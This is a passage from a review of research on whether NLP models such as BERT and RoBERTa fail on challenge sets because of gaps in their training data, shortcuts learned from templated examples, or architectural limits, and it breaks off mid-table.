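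Min and colleagues made their examples by swapping the subject and object of sentences from MultiNLI. For instance, they changed "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" to "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the second sentence as not entailed by the first. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the roughly 297,000 MultiNLI pairs they used and trained BERT on the mixture, whereas inoculation by fine-tuning trains on the new examples alone. The new pairs made up at most about 0.4% of the data.

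Adding 405 pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the subject–object swaps in HANS from 19% to 100%, while adding 101 pairs raised it only to 53%. The 19% is an average over 100 training runs, which explains why it differs from the 0% that McCoy and colleagues found for a single model. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84% throughout. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels didn't help, so the improvement depended on what the examples showed about grammar.

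The more important results are for constructions absent from the added pairs. For most of these constructions, accuracy on non-entailment pairs rose a great deal, but a model can achieve this just by answering "entailment" less often. The table therefore also gives accuracy on entailment pairs, and the average of the two accuracies, for BERT with no added pairs and with 1,215 of them.

| Construction in HANS | Not entailed | Entailed | Average |
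|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clauses ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Prepositional phrases ("the judge behind the manager") | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 70.5 → 87.5 |
| Conjunctions ("the presidents and the tourists") | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 73.5 |
| Passives ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 50.5 → 40 |

BERT became much better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair in examples with relative clauses and prepositional phrases. Swapping subjects and objects in simple sentences can't have produced a representation of how relative clauses work, so BERT very probably had one already. This is the study's best evidence for a missed connection.

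On passives, however, BERT's average accuracy fell below the 50% it would get by guessing. The few extra correct answers on non-entailed pairs therefore came from answering "entailment" less often, not from handling passives better. Even after adding 1,215 training pairs that used the passive, accuracy on the non-entailed passives was only 1%. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT's representation of the passive may be too weak, in which case both of their hypotheses are true of the same model.

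### How pretraining changes the dose

Both sets of results suggest that a small dose of challenging data works when earlier training has supplied the right features. If so, the dose a model needs should depend on how much earlier training it has had. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this with RoBERTa, a model with much the same design as BERT. The study pretrained new versions on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

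They built 20 tasks in which exactly two rules fit the training data. One rule is linguistic, such as whether the main verb of the sentence ends in "-ing". The other is superficial, such as whether the sentence contains the word "the". The two rules always give the same answer in ordinary training examples and always disagree in the test, so a model's answers show which rule it has learned. The test sentences also come from different templates, so a model can't pass by memorising sentence patterns.

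Warstadt and colleagues first checked that each model could learn each rule when the training data made clear which one to use. Nearly all of them could, including most of those with little pretraining. The models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly on two of the four linguistic features, and the main comparison leaves out the models that failed. Yet when both rules fitted the data, every model except the public RoBERTa generally chose the superficial one, even though these models represented the linguistic feature.

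Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training examples with examples that only the linguistic rule got right.

| Words of pretraining | Dose at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | It never fully did, even with 100 examples |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 examples |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 examples |
| About 30 billion | The model often chose this rule with no such examples |

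These are overall patterns, and some pairs of rules were much harder than others. Few of the models had any bias toward a rule based on sentence length, but most had a strong bias toward rules based on capital letters. In one task pitting capital letters against irregular past-tense verbs, the RoBERTa versions pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 examples to adopt the linguistic rule, while the public RoBERTa needed 10.

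The formula for a finite list of rules would give the same answer for all these models, because the list always has two rules. It omits *inductive bias*, a learner's preference among rules that fit the data equally well. Pretraining changes this preference, and a model that leans towards the right rule needs fewer examples to adopt it. The results therefore refine the view by showing that a failure can persist in a model that has learned every feature it needs, and that the amount of challenging data needed to repair it measures how strongly the model prefers another rule.

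However, the linguistic features in these tasks are simple, while natural language inference combines grammar, word meaning and world knowledge. Warstadt and colleagues expect models to need more data before they learn and prefer such complex features. That would explain why the public RoBERTa often favours linguistic rules in these tasks but still takes shortcuts in inference.

### Teaching logic without losing the original task

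The numerical reasoning test in the 2019 experiment left it unclear whether inoculation could teach a real kind of inference without harming the original skill. *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) showed that it could, at least for BERT. The paper's *semantic fragments* are small parts of English whose logic is defined precisely enough that a program can generate sentence pairs and label them correctly.

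Six of the eight fragments cover negation, "and", quantifiers such as "every", counting, conditionals and comparatives. For example, "Dave has only visited Israel" entails "Dave didn't visit Russia" and contradicts "Dave didn't visit Israel". The other two, one simple and one hard, cover *monotonicity*, which is whether a sentence still follows when a word is replaced with a more general or more specific one. "All dogs danced" entails "All poodles danced" but not "All mammals danced". Each of the six logic fragments has 3,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and the two sets share no names of people or places.

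Richardson and colleagues also stopped choosing the fine-tuned model by its challenge score alone. For each dose k, from 50 to 3,000 examples, they trained J versions of the model with different settings and kept the one with the best average over both tasks:

M* = argmax over M in {M₁, …, M_J} of ½ [S_frag(M) + S_orig(M)]

S_frag is the model's accuracy on the fragment, and S_orig is its accuracy on the original task. "Argmax" selects the version of the model with the highest average of the two. This is called *lossless inoculation*, though the rule limits losses without preventing them. For example, a version that gains 20 points on the fragment and loses 15 on the original task would beat one that gains 4 and loses none.

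BERT scored 46% or 47% on the logic fragments before inoculation, depending on its earlier inference training, and 98.0% after. Always choosing the most common label would score 35%. On the monotonicity fragments, BERT's accuracy rose from 63% or less to 97.8%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI fell by only 1.3 points on average, to 83.7%. ESIM and the decomposable attention model lost considerably more on MultiNLI, and the decomposable attention model never reached high accuracy on comparatives.

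The labels were hard to guess from crude cues. A simple network trained on the fragments reached only 52% on logic and 59% on monotonicity. Richardson and colleagues concluded that when a model has such a gap, "one can plug this hole by simply generating synthetic data" and retraining the model, though they warned that some repairs would reduce accuracy on the original task.

This is strong evidence that BERT's failure came from its training data and not its design, but weaker evidence that BERT already knew the logic. Inoculation used up to 3,000 examples, and models with no previous training on inference also learned nearly every fragment from the same examples, so BERT may have learned much of the logic during inoculation. A gap in the training data can mean that the model never learned something or that it never learned to use what it knew, and only the second kind should be fixable with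 very few examples.

### A rule about negation

A test can tell these two possibilities apart only if it requires knowledge that the inoculation examples don't contain. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) designed such a test in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. They replaced one noun in sentences from the photo-caption dataset with a more general or more specific one, which gave 2,678 pairs.

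Holding flowers entails holding plants, but the word "not" reverses the direction of the inference, so *not* holding plants entails *not* holding flowers. The noun falls under a "not" in 1,202 of the pairs and doesn't in the other 1,476. Half the pairs are entailment and half are neutral, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

After ordinary training on the photo-caption data, BERT got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right, but only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing between the two answers would have scored about 50%, so BERT evidently picked up how the two nouns were related but answered as if "not" weren't there. It could hardly have learned to handle "not" from the photo-caption training data, since only 38 of the pairs have a negation in both sentences.

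Adding MultiNLI to the training data changed almost nothing, even though about 18,000 of its examples have a negation in both sentences. Geiger and colleagues suspect that few of those examples depend on the reversal. If so, the training data lacked the right kind of example, and a larger dataset collected in the same way would not have filled the gap.

They then inoculated BERT on about 1,000 of the negated pairs and tested it on the other 200. The two sets shared no swapped nouns, so a model that had memorised how particular nouns behave after "not" would fail. BERT scored 90.0%, and its accuracy on the original photo-caption test went from 90.8% to 90.5%, so it had not begun to reverse all its answers. However, the test is fairly small and narrow, as its 200 pairs fall under only six nouns, and "dog" and "building" account for 152 of them.

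BERT did even better, scoring 96.7% with no previous inference training. Without pretraining it scored 62.3%, only a little above guessing. ESIM likewise scored 98.0% with pretrained word vectors and 35.5% without them. These results are unsurprising, since nothing in the inoculation examples could teach a model that a poodle is a dog. They confirm that the successful models got their knowledge of words from pretraining and learned from the examples how "not" affects inferences based on it.

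A high score on unseen nouns suggests that BERT learned a general rule, but does not show what happens inside the network. The rule Geiger and colleagues had in mind has two steps:

1. Work out which of the two nouns is more general.
2. Reverse the result if the sentences contain "not".

If BERT follows this rule, some vector inside it should encode the result of the first step. To find one, the researchers ran BERT on one pair and replaced a vector with the one from the same position in a run on another pair. If vectors at that position encode the relation between the nouns, BERT's answer should flip when the two pairs have opposite relations and stay the same otherwise.

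They tried 36 positions on a sample of pairs and chose the third-layer vector for the swapped noun in the hypothesis. They then made about 7 million transplants there, one for every combination of two examples. In four groups of examples, of 98, 63, 47 and 37, every transplant had the effect that the rule predicts. If the transplants had made BERT's answers random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be less than one hundred-millionth.

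The four groups cover only about 9% of the dataset, which is why Geiger and colleagues say that BERT "partially embeds" the rule. They searched thoroughly at only one position, so BERT may follow the rule more widely than they could detect. On the other hand, random answers are an easy standard to beat, since a network that followed a different rule wouldn't answer at random either. Geiger and colleagues also examined BERT only after inoculation. Running the same transplants beforehand would have helped show whether BERT already had the first step and the examples only had to add the second, as the 2.2% score suggests.

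### Repairs since 2025

Much recent work on shortcuts assumes that a model has useful features and tries to make it rely on them. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, argue that most earlier repairs improve only the final classifier and leave the representations mostly unchanged. Their method tries to change the representations. It uses the errors of a small, weak model to find training examples that contradict the shortcut. When the main model trains on an ordinary example, the method mixes in part of the representation of one of these exceptions that has the same label.

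On inference data where the MultiNLI shortcuts fail, BERT scored 62.4% with ordinary training, 72.3% with a new last layer and 75.6% with the new method. The new last layer therefore gave about three-quarters of the new method's improvement without changing the representations, much as in the MultiNLI results from 2022. The new method also helped T5 and GPT-2, which have different designs from BERT. T5 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) went from 78.9% to 84.5% on HANS. All of these models are small by present standards.

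Some repairs only remove parts of the model. The method in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a small sample of multiple-choice questions to find the neurons (individual units of the network) that contribute most to the model's answers, and removes some of them from a single layer. Removing neurons cannot supply a missing feature, so any improvement must come from features the model already had.

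Matton and colleagues go further and don't change the model at all. Their method uses a second model to rewrite each text with every possible value of the shortcut, then averages the first model's answers. In the invented example of the surgeon, the classifier would give 21% for the original biography and 95% for a version about a man. The average, 58%, gives the right answer. In tests on six large language models and two text classification tasks, the best version of the method often performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data.

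This is fairly direct evidence that current models can encode the right feature while a shortcut distorts their answers. But it covers only shortcuts that someone has already identified and that a second model can edit out of a text. The second model can easily change "he" to "she", but it is hard to see how it could remove the word overlap between two sentences without changing what they say.

The argument from two rules is too simple when a model has more than one shortcut available. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) repeats an earlier warning that a model that relies less on some shortcuts may rely more on others. If two of three available rules are shortcuts, and the inoculation examples contradict only one of them, the model can fit the examples perfectly by switching to the other shortcut.

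## The view that models learn the challenge set and not the skill

A model that stops using one shortcut may learn another from the challenge set itself. The way a challenge set is constructed leaves patterns in it, such as a phrase that recurs in all the examples. Inoculation and test examples are usually constructed the same way, so a model can close the whole performance gap just by learning to recognise these patterns. A sceptic can therefore accept that 100 examples closed a gap and still doubt that the model learned anything about language.

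To check this, researchers need a *held-out variant*, a test of the same skill that differs from the inoculation examples in a controlled way. The improvement should carry over to the variant if the examples led the model to use a skill it already had, but most of it should disappear if the model learned the pattern used to build the examples.

### Moving the distracting sentence

Jia and Liang ran such a test in 2017, two years before Liu and colleagues proposed inoculation, to see whether a question-answering model could learn to resist their distracting sentences. They generated one for every example in the SQuAD training set, but skipped the usual step of having online workers correct the grammar, which would have cost too much. Then they trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together, using far more altered examples than inoculation does.

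The retrained model did almost as well with a distracting sentence as without one. Jia and Liang then changed the test by moving the distracting sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and replacing the fake answers. Their program had only one fake answer for each of 26 types. The fake person, for example, changed from "Jeff Dean" to "Charles Babbage".

| Test questions | F1 after training on original data | F1 after training on original and altered data |
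|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end, usual fake answers | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the beginning, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining closed 87% of the gap on the original distractor test but only 12% on the changed one. The ordinary model scored about the same on both, so the changed test wasn't harder in itself. Jia and Liang suggest that the retrained BiDAF had just learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Without the changed test, the new examples would have seemed to fix the blind spot.

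Because they made both changes at once, their scores don't show which one lowered performance. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (Wang and Bansal, 2018) separated the two using a stronger version of BiDAF. After training on distractors like Jia and Liang's, this model scored 79.6 when the distractor came last. Moving the distractor to the beginning lowered the score to 52.0, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it to 46.9. So the position accounts for about 28 of the 33 points lost.

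Wang and Bansal then varied the training examples by putting each distractor at a random place in the paragraph and choosing its fake answer at random from SQuAD's real answers of the same type. The model now scored between 76 and 77.5 on all four distractor tests, wherever the distractor appeared. On ordinary questions it scored 83.5, about a point less than a model that had never trained on distractors.

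Random placement sometimes puts the distractor at the beginning or the end, so that isn't quite a test on new material. A better test used a model trained with distractors only in the middle of paragraphs, which scored about 74 with the distractor at the beginning and 75 with it at the end. A model trained with distractors only at the beginning scored 79.8 there but 60.2 at the end. Ignoring the first sentence is an easy rule to learn and probably makes a model miss few right answers, but a model that ignored the middle of every paragraph would miss many.

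These results support the sceptical view of Jia and Liang's original training examples, but they also show that the problem was the examples' uniformity and that training on distractors can work. The varied examples are still uniform in one way, since every distractor is a statement made by altering the question. A model might therefore do well by rejecting near-copies of the question and still be fooled by a distractor worded differently.

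### Building examples that differ in one respect

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, applied this kind of test to inoculation. They argued that a successful inoculation doesn't show whether a model has learned the general skill or only fitted the particular examples. To find out, they needed large sets of examples that differed in only one known respect.

They studied two kinds of inference. *Dative alternation* is the choice English offers between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The other was numerical reasoning with "more than" and "less than", where 3 apples on the table entails more than 2 apples on the table. They built the examples in five steps:

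1. Find a real premise in MultiNLI, such as "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases."
2. Replace at least four phrases with blanks but keep the words that matter for the inference, here "lend".
3. Ask online workers to fill each blank in six ways, with phrases at most one word longer or shorter than the original.
4. Combine the phrases in every possible way, which gives hundreds of premises with the same structure.
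5. Generate hypotheses by rules that fix the correct label.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land | They have promised to lend some of their land to Italy | Entailment |
| | They have promised to lend some of their land | Entailment |
| | They have promised to lend Italy | Contradiction |
| My marriage lasted more than 7 years | It lasted more than 2 years | Entailment |
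| | It lasted 8 years | Neutral |
| | It lasted less than 5 years | Contradiction |

The sentences in the table are shortened. The method produced 91,000 dative examples from 28 templates and 602,000 numerical examples from 30. Rozen and colleagues also sorted the templates by sentence length and by how deep the key word is in the sentence's grammatical structure. Simple premises have fewer than 16 words, and complex ones have more than 25.

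Their model was BERT, trained on MultiNLI. Before inoculation, it classified 99.9% of the dative entailments correctly but only 2.3% of the contradictions, as expected of a model that predicts "entailment" whenever the words overlap. On the numerical examples it scored 39.8%, compared with 33% for guessing, and it almost never predicted "neutral".

They started with plain inoculation, using different templates for training and testing. On dative alternation, 4,000 examples raised accuracy on the contradictions to about 90% and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by about 2 points. Numerical reasoning required about 10,000 examples. With 100,000, the model was nearly perfect, but its MultiNLI accuracy fell by up to 6.5 points. By the 2019 criteria, these recoveries suggest a blind spot in MultiNLI for both skills.

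### New verbs and longer sentences

In one of two tests on dative alternation, Rozen and colleagues kept the templates fixed and changed only the verb. BERT did about as well on verbs it hadn't seen during inoculation as on those it had. They concluded that the model recognises the construction independently of the verb, and that inoculation examples for this skill don't need a wide variety of verbs.

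In the other, they changed the complexity of the sentences. BERT did well on simple sentences whichever kind it had trained on. On complex sentences, it did worse after training on simple ones than after training on complex ones. They concluded that the model hadn't learned dative alternation independently of word position.

The success with new verbs is less impressive than it first appears. In the example about Italy, the contradictory hypothesis is the premise with its end cut off, and neither of the entailed hypotheses is. A model could learn to answer "contradiction" to any cut-off sentence without knowing anything about lending or baking. This rule works for every verb, but it would fail in longer sentences where other words follow the two objects. The observed pattern fits this rule, but it also fits a model that understands the construction and loses track of it in long sentences.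 Adding cut-off hypotheses that are true, such as "She sang" after "She sang in the kitchen", would help distinguish these two explanations.

### New numbers

The numerical results are the stronger evidence for the sceptical view. After 3,000 examples, models trained on simple sentences scored within about 3 points of those trained on complex ones. Rozen and colleagues suggest that the model was learning local patterns such as "more than X", which don't depend on the rest of the sentence.

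BERT's performance depended heavily on the range of the numbers. After inoculation on examples with numbers from 30 to 49, it did well on test examples in that range. On 60–79 and 200–299, it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 inoculation examples and seemed to have stopped improving, although the templates were the same throughout. Results on numbers from 1,000 to 9,999 were much the same as on 200–299.

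Even a score near 70% overstates the model's numerical ability. Once the wording around the numbers is fixed, at most two of the three labels are possible. For instance, "more than 7" entails "more than" any smaller number and is neutral towards "more than" any larger one. A model that could interpret the phrases but not compare the numbers could therefore get at least half the pairs right by always choosing the more likely label for each wording. Liu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the earlier numerical test, where three rules about the position of these phrases scored 82%.

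Rozen and colleagues think BERT may mostly have memorised pairs of numbers. This is plausible for the narrow range, where 20 numbers make 400 ordered pairs, so 20,000 examples would show each pair about 50 times. Memorising pairs can't fully explain the plain test, which used numbers from 2 to 999, because 100,000 examples could cover at most a tenth of the almost one million ordered pairs. In that test the model more likely learned roughly how large each number is, since each would have appeared about 200 times if the program drew them evenly. It could then compare familiar numbers in new combinations, but it would have no basis for judging the size of a number it had never seen.

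Plain inoculation can reach the wrong verdict. In this case, the training and test examples used different templates but the same numbers, so the test could not show whether the model could compare new numbers. The rise in the score suggested a blind spot in MultiNLI. When the test used numbers held out from training, most of the improvement disappeared, and Rozen and colleagues concluded that the model had an "inherent weakness".

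That conclusion may go too far. Training examples with numbers from 30 to 49 don't show how to order 60 and 79, so BERT would have had to learn that in pretraining. Pretraining did supply the missing knowledge in the negation experiment by Geiger and colleagues, which used different nouns for training and testing. The numerical result shows only that BERT didn't apply any such knowledge about numbers after this kind of training, not that it can't learn it.

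### When people write the hard examples

This might happen because programs generated the examples, and program-generated text is more repetitive than what people write. In *adversarial data collection*, people write examples while a model answers them, and they earn a bonus for each one the model gets wrong. These examples don't share a template, so one might expect training on them to teach a more general skill.

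Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They assigned online workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model present. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Without random assignment, any difference might have come from better writers or easier passages. The study took seven months and about $50,000.

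They then trained models on equal numbers of questions of each kind and tested them on several other datasets. The table gives the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on about 11,300 ordinary questions or the same number that had fooled BERT.

| Test dataset | Ordinary questions | Questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 12.8 | 21.9 |
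| Earlier questions written to fool BERT | 20.0 | 30.2 |
| DROP | 24.4 | 34.1 |
| SQuAD | 66.4 | 60.0 |
| NewsQA | 44.0 | 33.8 |
| TriviaQA | 47.0 | 37.0 |

Training on hard questions helped models answer other hard questions but usually hurt their performance on other datasets. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, ordinary questions gave significantly better results than hard ones on 9 of 12 outside datasets, and by more than 10 points on 6 of those 9. DROP was an exception, but its builders had also collected questions designed to defeat a model.

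The likely reason here, unlike in the distractor experiment, is that people who are trying to fool a model soon notice what it is good at and stop asking about it. In the comparison that used BERT, 148 of the 1,130 ordinary development questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the 1,130 that had fooled BERT. The questions that had fooled BERT also required numerical reasoning more often, which may be another reason for the improvement on DROP. A model trained on such questions has had little practice with common kinds of question, though it hasn't necessarily memorised a trick.

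Two other results support this explanation. RoBERTa usually did better after training on a random selection of the questions written to fool BERT than after training only on the ones that did fool it. On SQuAD, for example, training on the random selection gave 65.4%, nearly as high as training on the ordinary questions did. And when Kaushik and colleagues mixed the hard questions with the original training data, they found little or no disadvantage on more of the outside datasets.

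### Many rounds of varied examples

A single round of collection targets the weaknesses of one version of a model. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, argued that the benefits of adversarial data collection would appear only after many rounds. If researchers retrain the model after each round, old tricks stop fooling it and the writers have to find new ones, so over time the examples should cover much more of the task.

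They tested this on natural language inference and limited it to ten paragraphs, so that 20 rounds would cover the material thoroughly. In each round, workers wrote 550 hypotheses about the paragraphs, other workers checked the labels, and the researchers retrained RoBERTa on everything collected so far. For comparison, they also ran 20 rounds with a model that never changed and 20 with no model. The final test was nearly 1,000 hypotheses that experts wrote about the same paragraphs without trying to fool any particular model.

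After 20 rounds, the examples collected against the changing model gave the best results. RoBERTa got 84.4% of the expert test right (people got 93.2%), making 26% fewer errors than after training on the examples written with no model. ALBERT, which played no part in collecting the hard examples, scored 85.8% after training on them and 83.1% after training on those written with no model. So hard examples can improve performance on a test that wasn't built to be adversarial, if they are numerous and varied enough.

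The reply is weaker at the doses that inoculation uses. Ordinary examples gave the best results through the first four rounds, by which time the workers had produced at most about 1,400 usable hard examples. The largest dose in the 2019 experiment was 1,000 examples. Wallace and colleagues think a model may struggle to learn from a small set of difficult and varied examples. This suggests that a model learns more from varied examples but needs a larger number of them than it would if they were uniform, though from uniform examples it may learn only the recipe used to make them.

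The improvement also did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On HANS and on a MultiNLI test set, models trained on any of the three collections did about as well as the starting model. The HANS result is surprising because the hard examples gave almost no support to the word-overlap shortcut. When over 90% of a hypothesis's words came from the premise, the correct label was "entailment" only 47% of the time. Perhaps there were too few such examples, or perhaps what RoBERTa learned from long paragraphs didn't apply to HANS's short sentences. Either way, training on nearly 7,000 varied examples that people had written and checked did not stop the model from using the shortcut in general.

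### Distractors and current language models

Distracting text still causes language models to make errors, and recent work has examined more closely what training against it achieves. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built a generator of school maths problems that controls the number of irrelevant statements separately from the number of steps in the solution. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26% of the time with one irrelevant statement and 2% with fifteen.

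Yang and colleagues also trained models on such problems. Models trained on solutions of two to seven steps did much worse on longer ones, so the benefit stayed within the training range, as it had with BERT's numbers. They then extended the training problems to 15 steps. Adding many irrelevant statements to this broader training made models more robust on both familiar and unfamiliar problem types. However, the relevant and irrelevant statements all come from the same sentence templates, so these tests don't show whether the models could ignore distractions written in another style.

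*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) adds more varied distractions to eleven benchmarks. These are random documents, irrelevant chats or misleading text written for the particular question. For training, Lee and colleagues built a separate dataset with the same three kinds of distraction from different sources. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B, a fairly small language model. The average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the benchmarks with the lowest scores.

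| Distraction in the test | No extra training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random document | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 |
| Irrelevant chat | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 |
| Misleading text written for the question | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce given answers, made it worse in all three cases. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own answer is correct, made it better. Also rewarding it for identifying the helpful information improved the averages further. The pattern was less consistent for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its scores with random documents and irrelevant chats but raised them from 6.3 to 14.7 with misleading text.

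Varied examples were therefore not enough on their own, at least for Qwen3-4B. But the result doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning taught the model to ignore only the distractions in the training set. Lee and colleagues say that such fine-tuning often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities. A model that gets worse at the underlying tasks will score lower with distractions even if it has learned to ignore them.

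*Seirênes* (2026) reduces this problem by measuring how much accuracy a model loses when distractions are added. It trains a language model on maths problems with misleading hints, then tests it on other subjects and other kinds of change, such as maths problems with a different structure. A small loss can also mislead, because a model that already fails the clean questions has little accuracy to lose. Interpreting the loss therefore requires both the clean and distracted scores.

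### Choosing what to hold out

These experiments suggest an addition to the 2019 procedure. Besides measuring how much of the gap closes, researchers can measure how much of the improvement reaches a held-out variant. If C is the score on the challenge test set, V is the score on the variant, and the subscript is the dose, then

carry-over = (Vₖ − V₀) / (Cₖ − C₀)

In Jia and Liang's experiment, the carry-over was 4.9/35.6, or 14%. For Wang and Bansal's stronger model, it was 13% when both the position and the fake answers changed, and 28% when only the position changed.

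Changing one thing at a time shows what the model relied on, and so what the next set of examples should vary. For dative alternation, Rozen and colleagues could recommend more complex sentences without also calling for more verbs. Testing some changes together is still useful, because a model that has learned two cues may succeed when either one is missing and fail only when both are.

A model may carry over little to a variant because the variant is harder, so the comparison needs a control in which a model trains on the variant itself. In the dative experiment, models did better on complex sentences after training on complex sentences than after training on simple ones, so difficulty can't explain the whole failure. The number-range experiment lacked this control because it trained only on 30–49. The near-perfect score on numbers from 2 to 999 partly makes up for this, since it shows that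 BERT could learn to compare numbers in the other ranges when it had examples of them.

Each variant can rule out a particular simple explanation for a model's success, but no set of variants can fully prove that the model has a skill, because a sceptic can always ask for another. Researchers therefore need to work out in advance which simple explanations the inoculation examples allow. For the word-overlap set in the 2019 experiment, the variant would replace "and true is true" with a different irrelevant phrase. For a model trained to refuse harmful requests, the variant would be a kind of request that the training examples left out.

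## The view that some failures are limits of the learner

Some failures would persist whatever examples a researcher chose. For instance, the decomposable attention model ignores word order, and neither more examples nor more varied ones will change that. Supporters of the third view accept that training data have gaps and that models pick up a challenge set's templates, but they claim that some failures would remain even without these problems, because of how the model works or how it learns.

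### Three kinds of limit

A model's architecture determines which rules it can compute, and training sets its parameters so that it computes one of them. Either can cause a failure, so "limit" can refer to three different situations.

| Limit | What goes wrong | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation limit | No setting of the parameters computes the right rule | A different architecture, input encoding or output format |
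| Search limit | Some setting computes it, but training doesn't arrive there from any feasible dataset | A different training method, or labels for intermediate steps |
| Preference limit | Training can arrive at the right rule, but arrives at another one when both fit the data | Examples on which the two rules disagree, or different pretraining |

A preference limit is close to a training-data blind spot. Most of the RoBERTa versions that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained preferred superficial rules, but 100 suitable examples were usually enough to change that preference. The right data fixed the failure, so it was a blind spot by Liu and colleagues' definition. A preference becomes a learning limit when no feasible dataset can include the examples that would show which rule is correct. Input length is the main case, because every training set has a longest example and a model may later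 have to handle longer inputs.

Inoculation alone doesn't distinguish a model that can't represent the right rule from one that can represent it but can't learn it through training, because the performance gap stays open in both cases.

### A proof about word order

A representation limit is the only one of the three that a short proof can establish. Suppose the premise is "Ann is taller than Bob". The hypothesis "Ann is taller than Bob" follows from it, and the hypothesis "Bob is taller than Ann" contradicts it, but the basic model of Parikh and colleagues must give both hypotheses the same label.

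Write a₁ to a₅ for the vectors of the premise's words and b₁ to b₅ for those of the hypothesis. F, G and H are small networks whose parameters training adjusts. The model works in three steps:

1. **Attend.** Compute a score eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ) for each pair of words. Let βᵢ be the average of the hypothesis vectors, weighted in proportion to exp(eᵢⱼ), and let αⱼ be the matching average of the premise vectors.
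2. **Compare.** Compute v₁,ᵢ = G(aᵢ, βᵢ) for each premise word and v₂,ⱼ = G(bⱼ, αⱼ) for each hypothesis word.
3. **Aggregate.** Add up the comparisons to get v₁ = Σᵢ v₁,ᵢ and v₂ = Σⱼ v₂,ⱼ, and choose the label from H(v₁, v₂).

Swapping "Ann" and "Bob" in the hypothesis only reorders its five vectors. The weight of each hypothesis word in βᵢ depends on that word and on aᵢ, not on the word's position, so every βᵢ stays the same and so does v₁. On the hypothesis side, the comparison vector for "Ann" depends only on the vector for "Ann" and on the premise, so it is the same whether "Ann" comes first or last. The swap therefore reorders the five comparison vectors without changing their sum, v₂. Since H receives the same v₁ and v₂ for both hypotheses, it outputs the same label.

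This argument holds for any values inside F, G and H. Fine-tuning changes only those values, so no amount of challenging data can help. On a test made entirely of such pairs, the model could never score above 50%.

The model's high score on the photo-caption data gave little sign of this, but one of the errors that Parikh and colleagues list shows it. The premise describes horses pulling a carriage that holds people and a dog, and the hypothesis describes the horses riding in a carriage pulled by a dog. The model answered "entailment".

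The comparatives fragment depends far more on word order. In one example from Richardson and colleagues, John is taller than Gordon and Erik, and Mitchell is as tall as John. Mitchell is therefore taller than Gordon, but a model that ignores word order must give the same label to "Gordon is taller than Mitchell". After inoculation, the decomposable attention model averaged 71.7% on the six logic fragments, against 98.0% for BERT. The decomposable attention model did much better on monotonicity, at 93.5%, probably because a single substituted word determines the label for many of those pairs.

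Richardson and colleagues conclude that the poor result on comparatives "likely reveals a certain architectural limitation". Their caution is justified. The proof explains errors where the order of the names decides the label, but ESIM takes order into account and also lost a lot of accuracy on MultiNLI while learning comparatives, so comparatives must also be hard for some other reason.

### Fair tests

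Few failures come with a proof like this. For the rest, researchers first need to know that the training data contained enough information to determine the right generalisation, which makes the test a *fair test*. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, turned this requirement into a formal definition. (Two of them, Geiger and Potts, later ran the experiment on negation with BERT.)

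Their small example has eight sentences of propositional logic. Each consists of a truth value, the symbol ⇒ ("if … then"), an operator and a second truth value. The operator ¬ reverses the value after it, and ε leaves it unchanged. A statement with ⇒ is false only if its left side is true and its right side is false. Four of the sentences are for training.

| Training sentence | Value of the right side | Value of the whole sentence |
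|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| F ⇒ εT | T | T |

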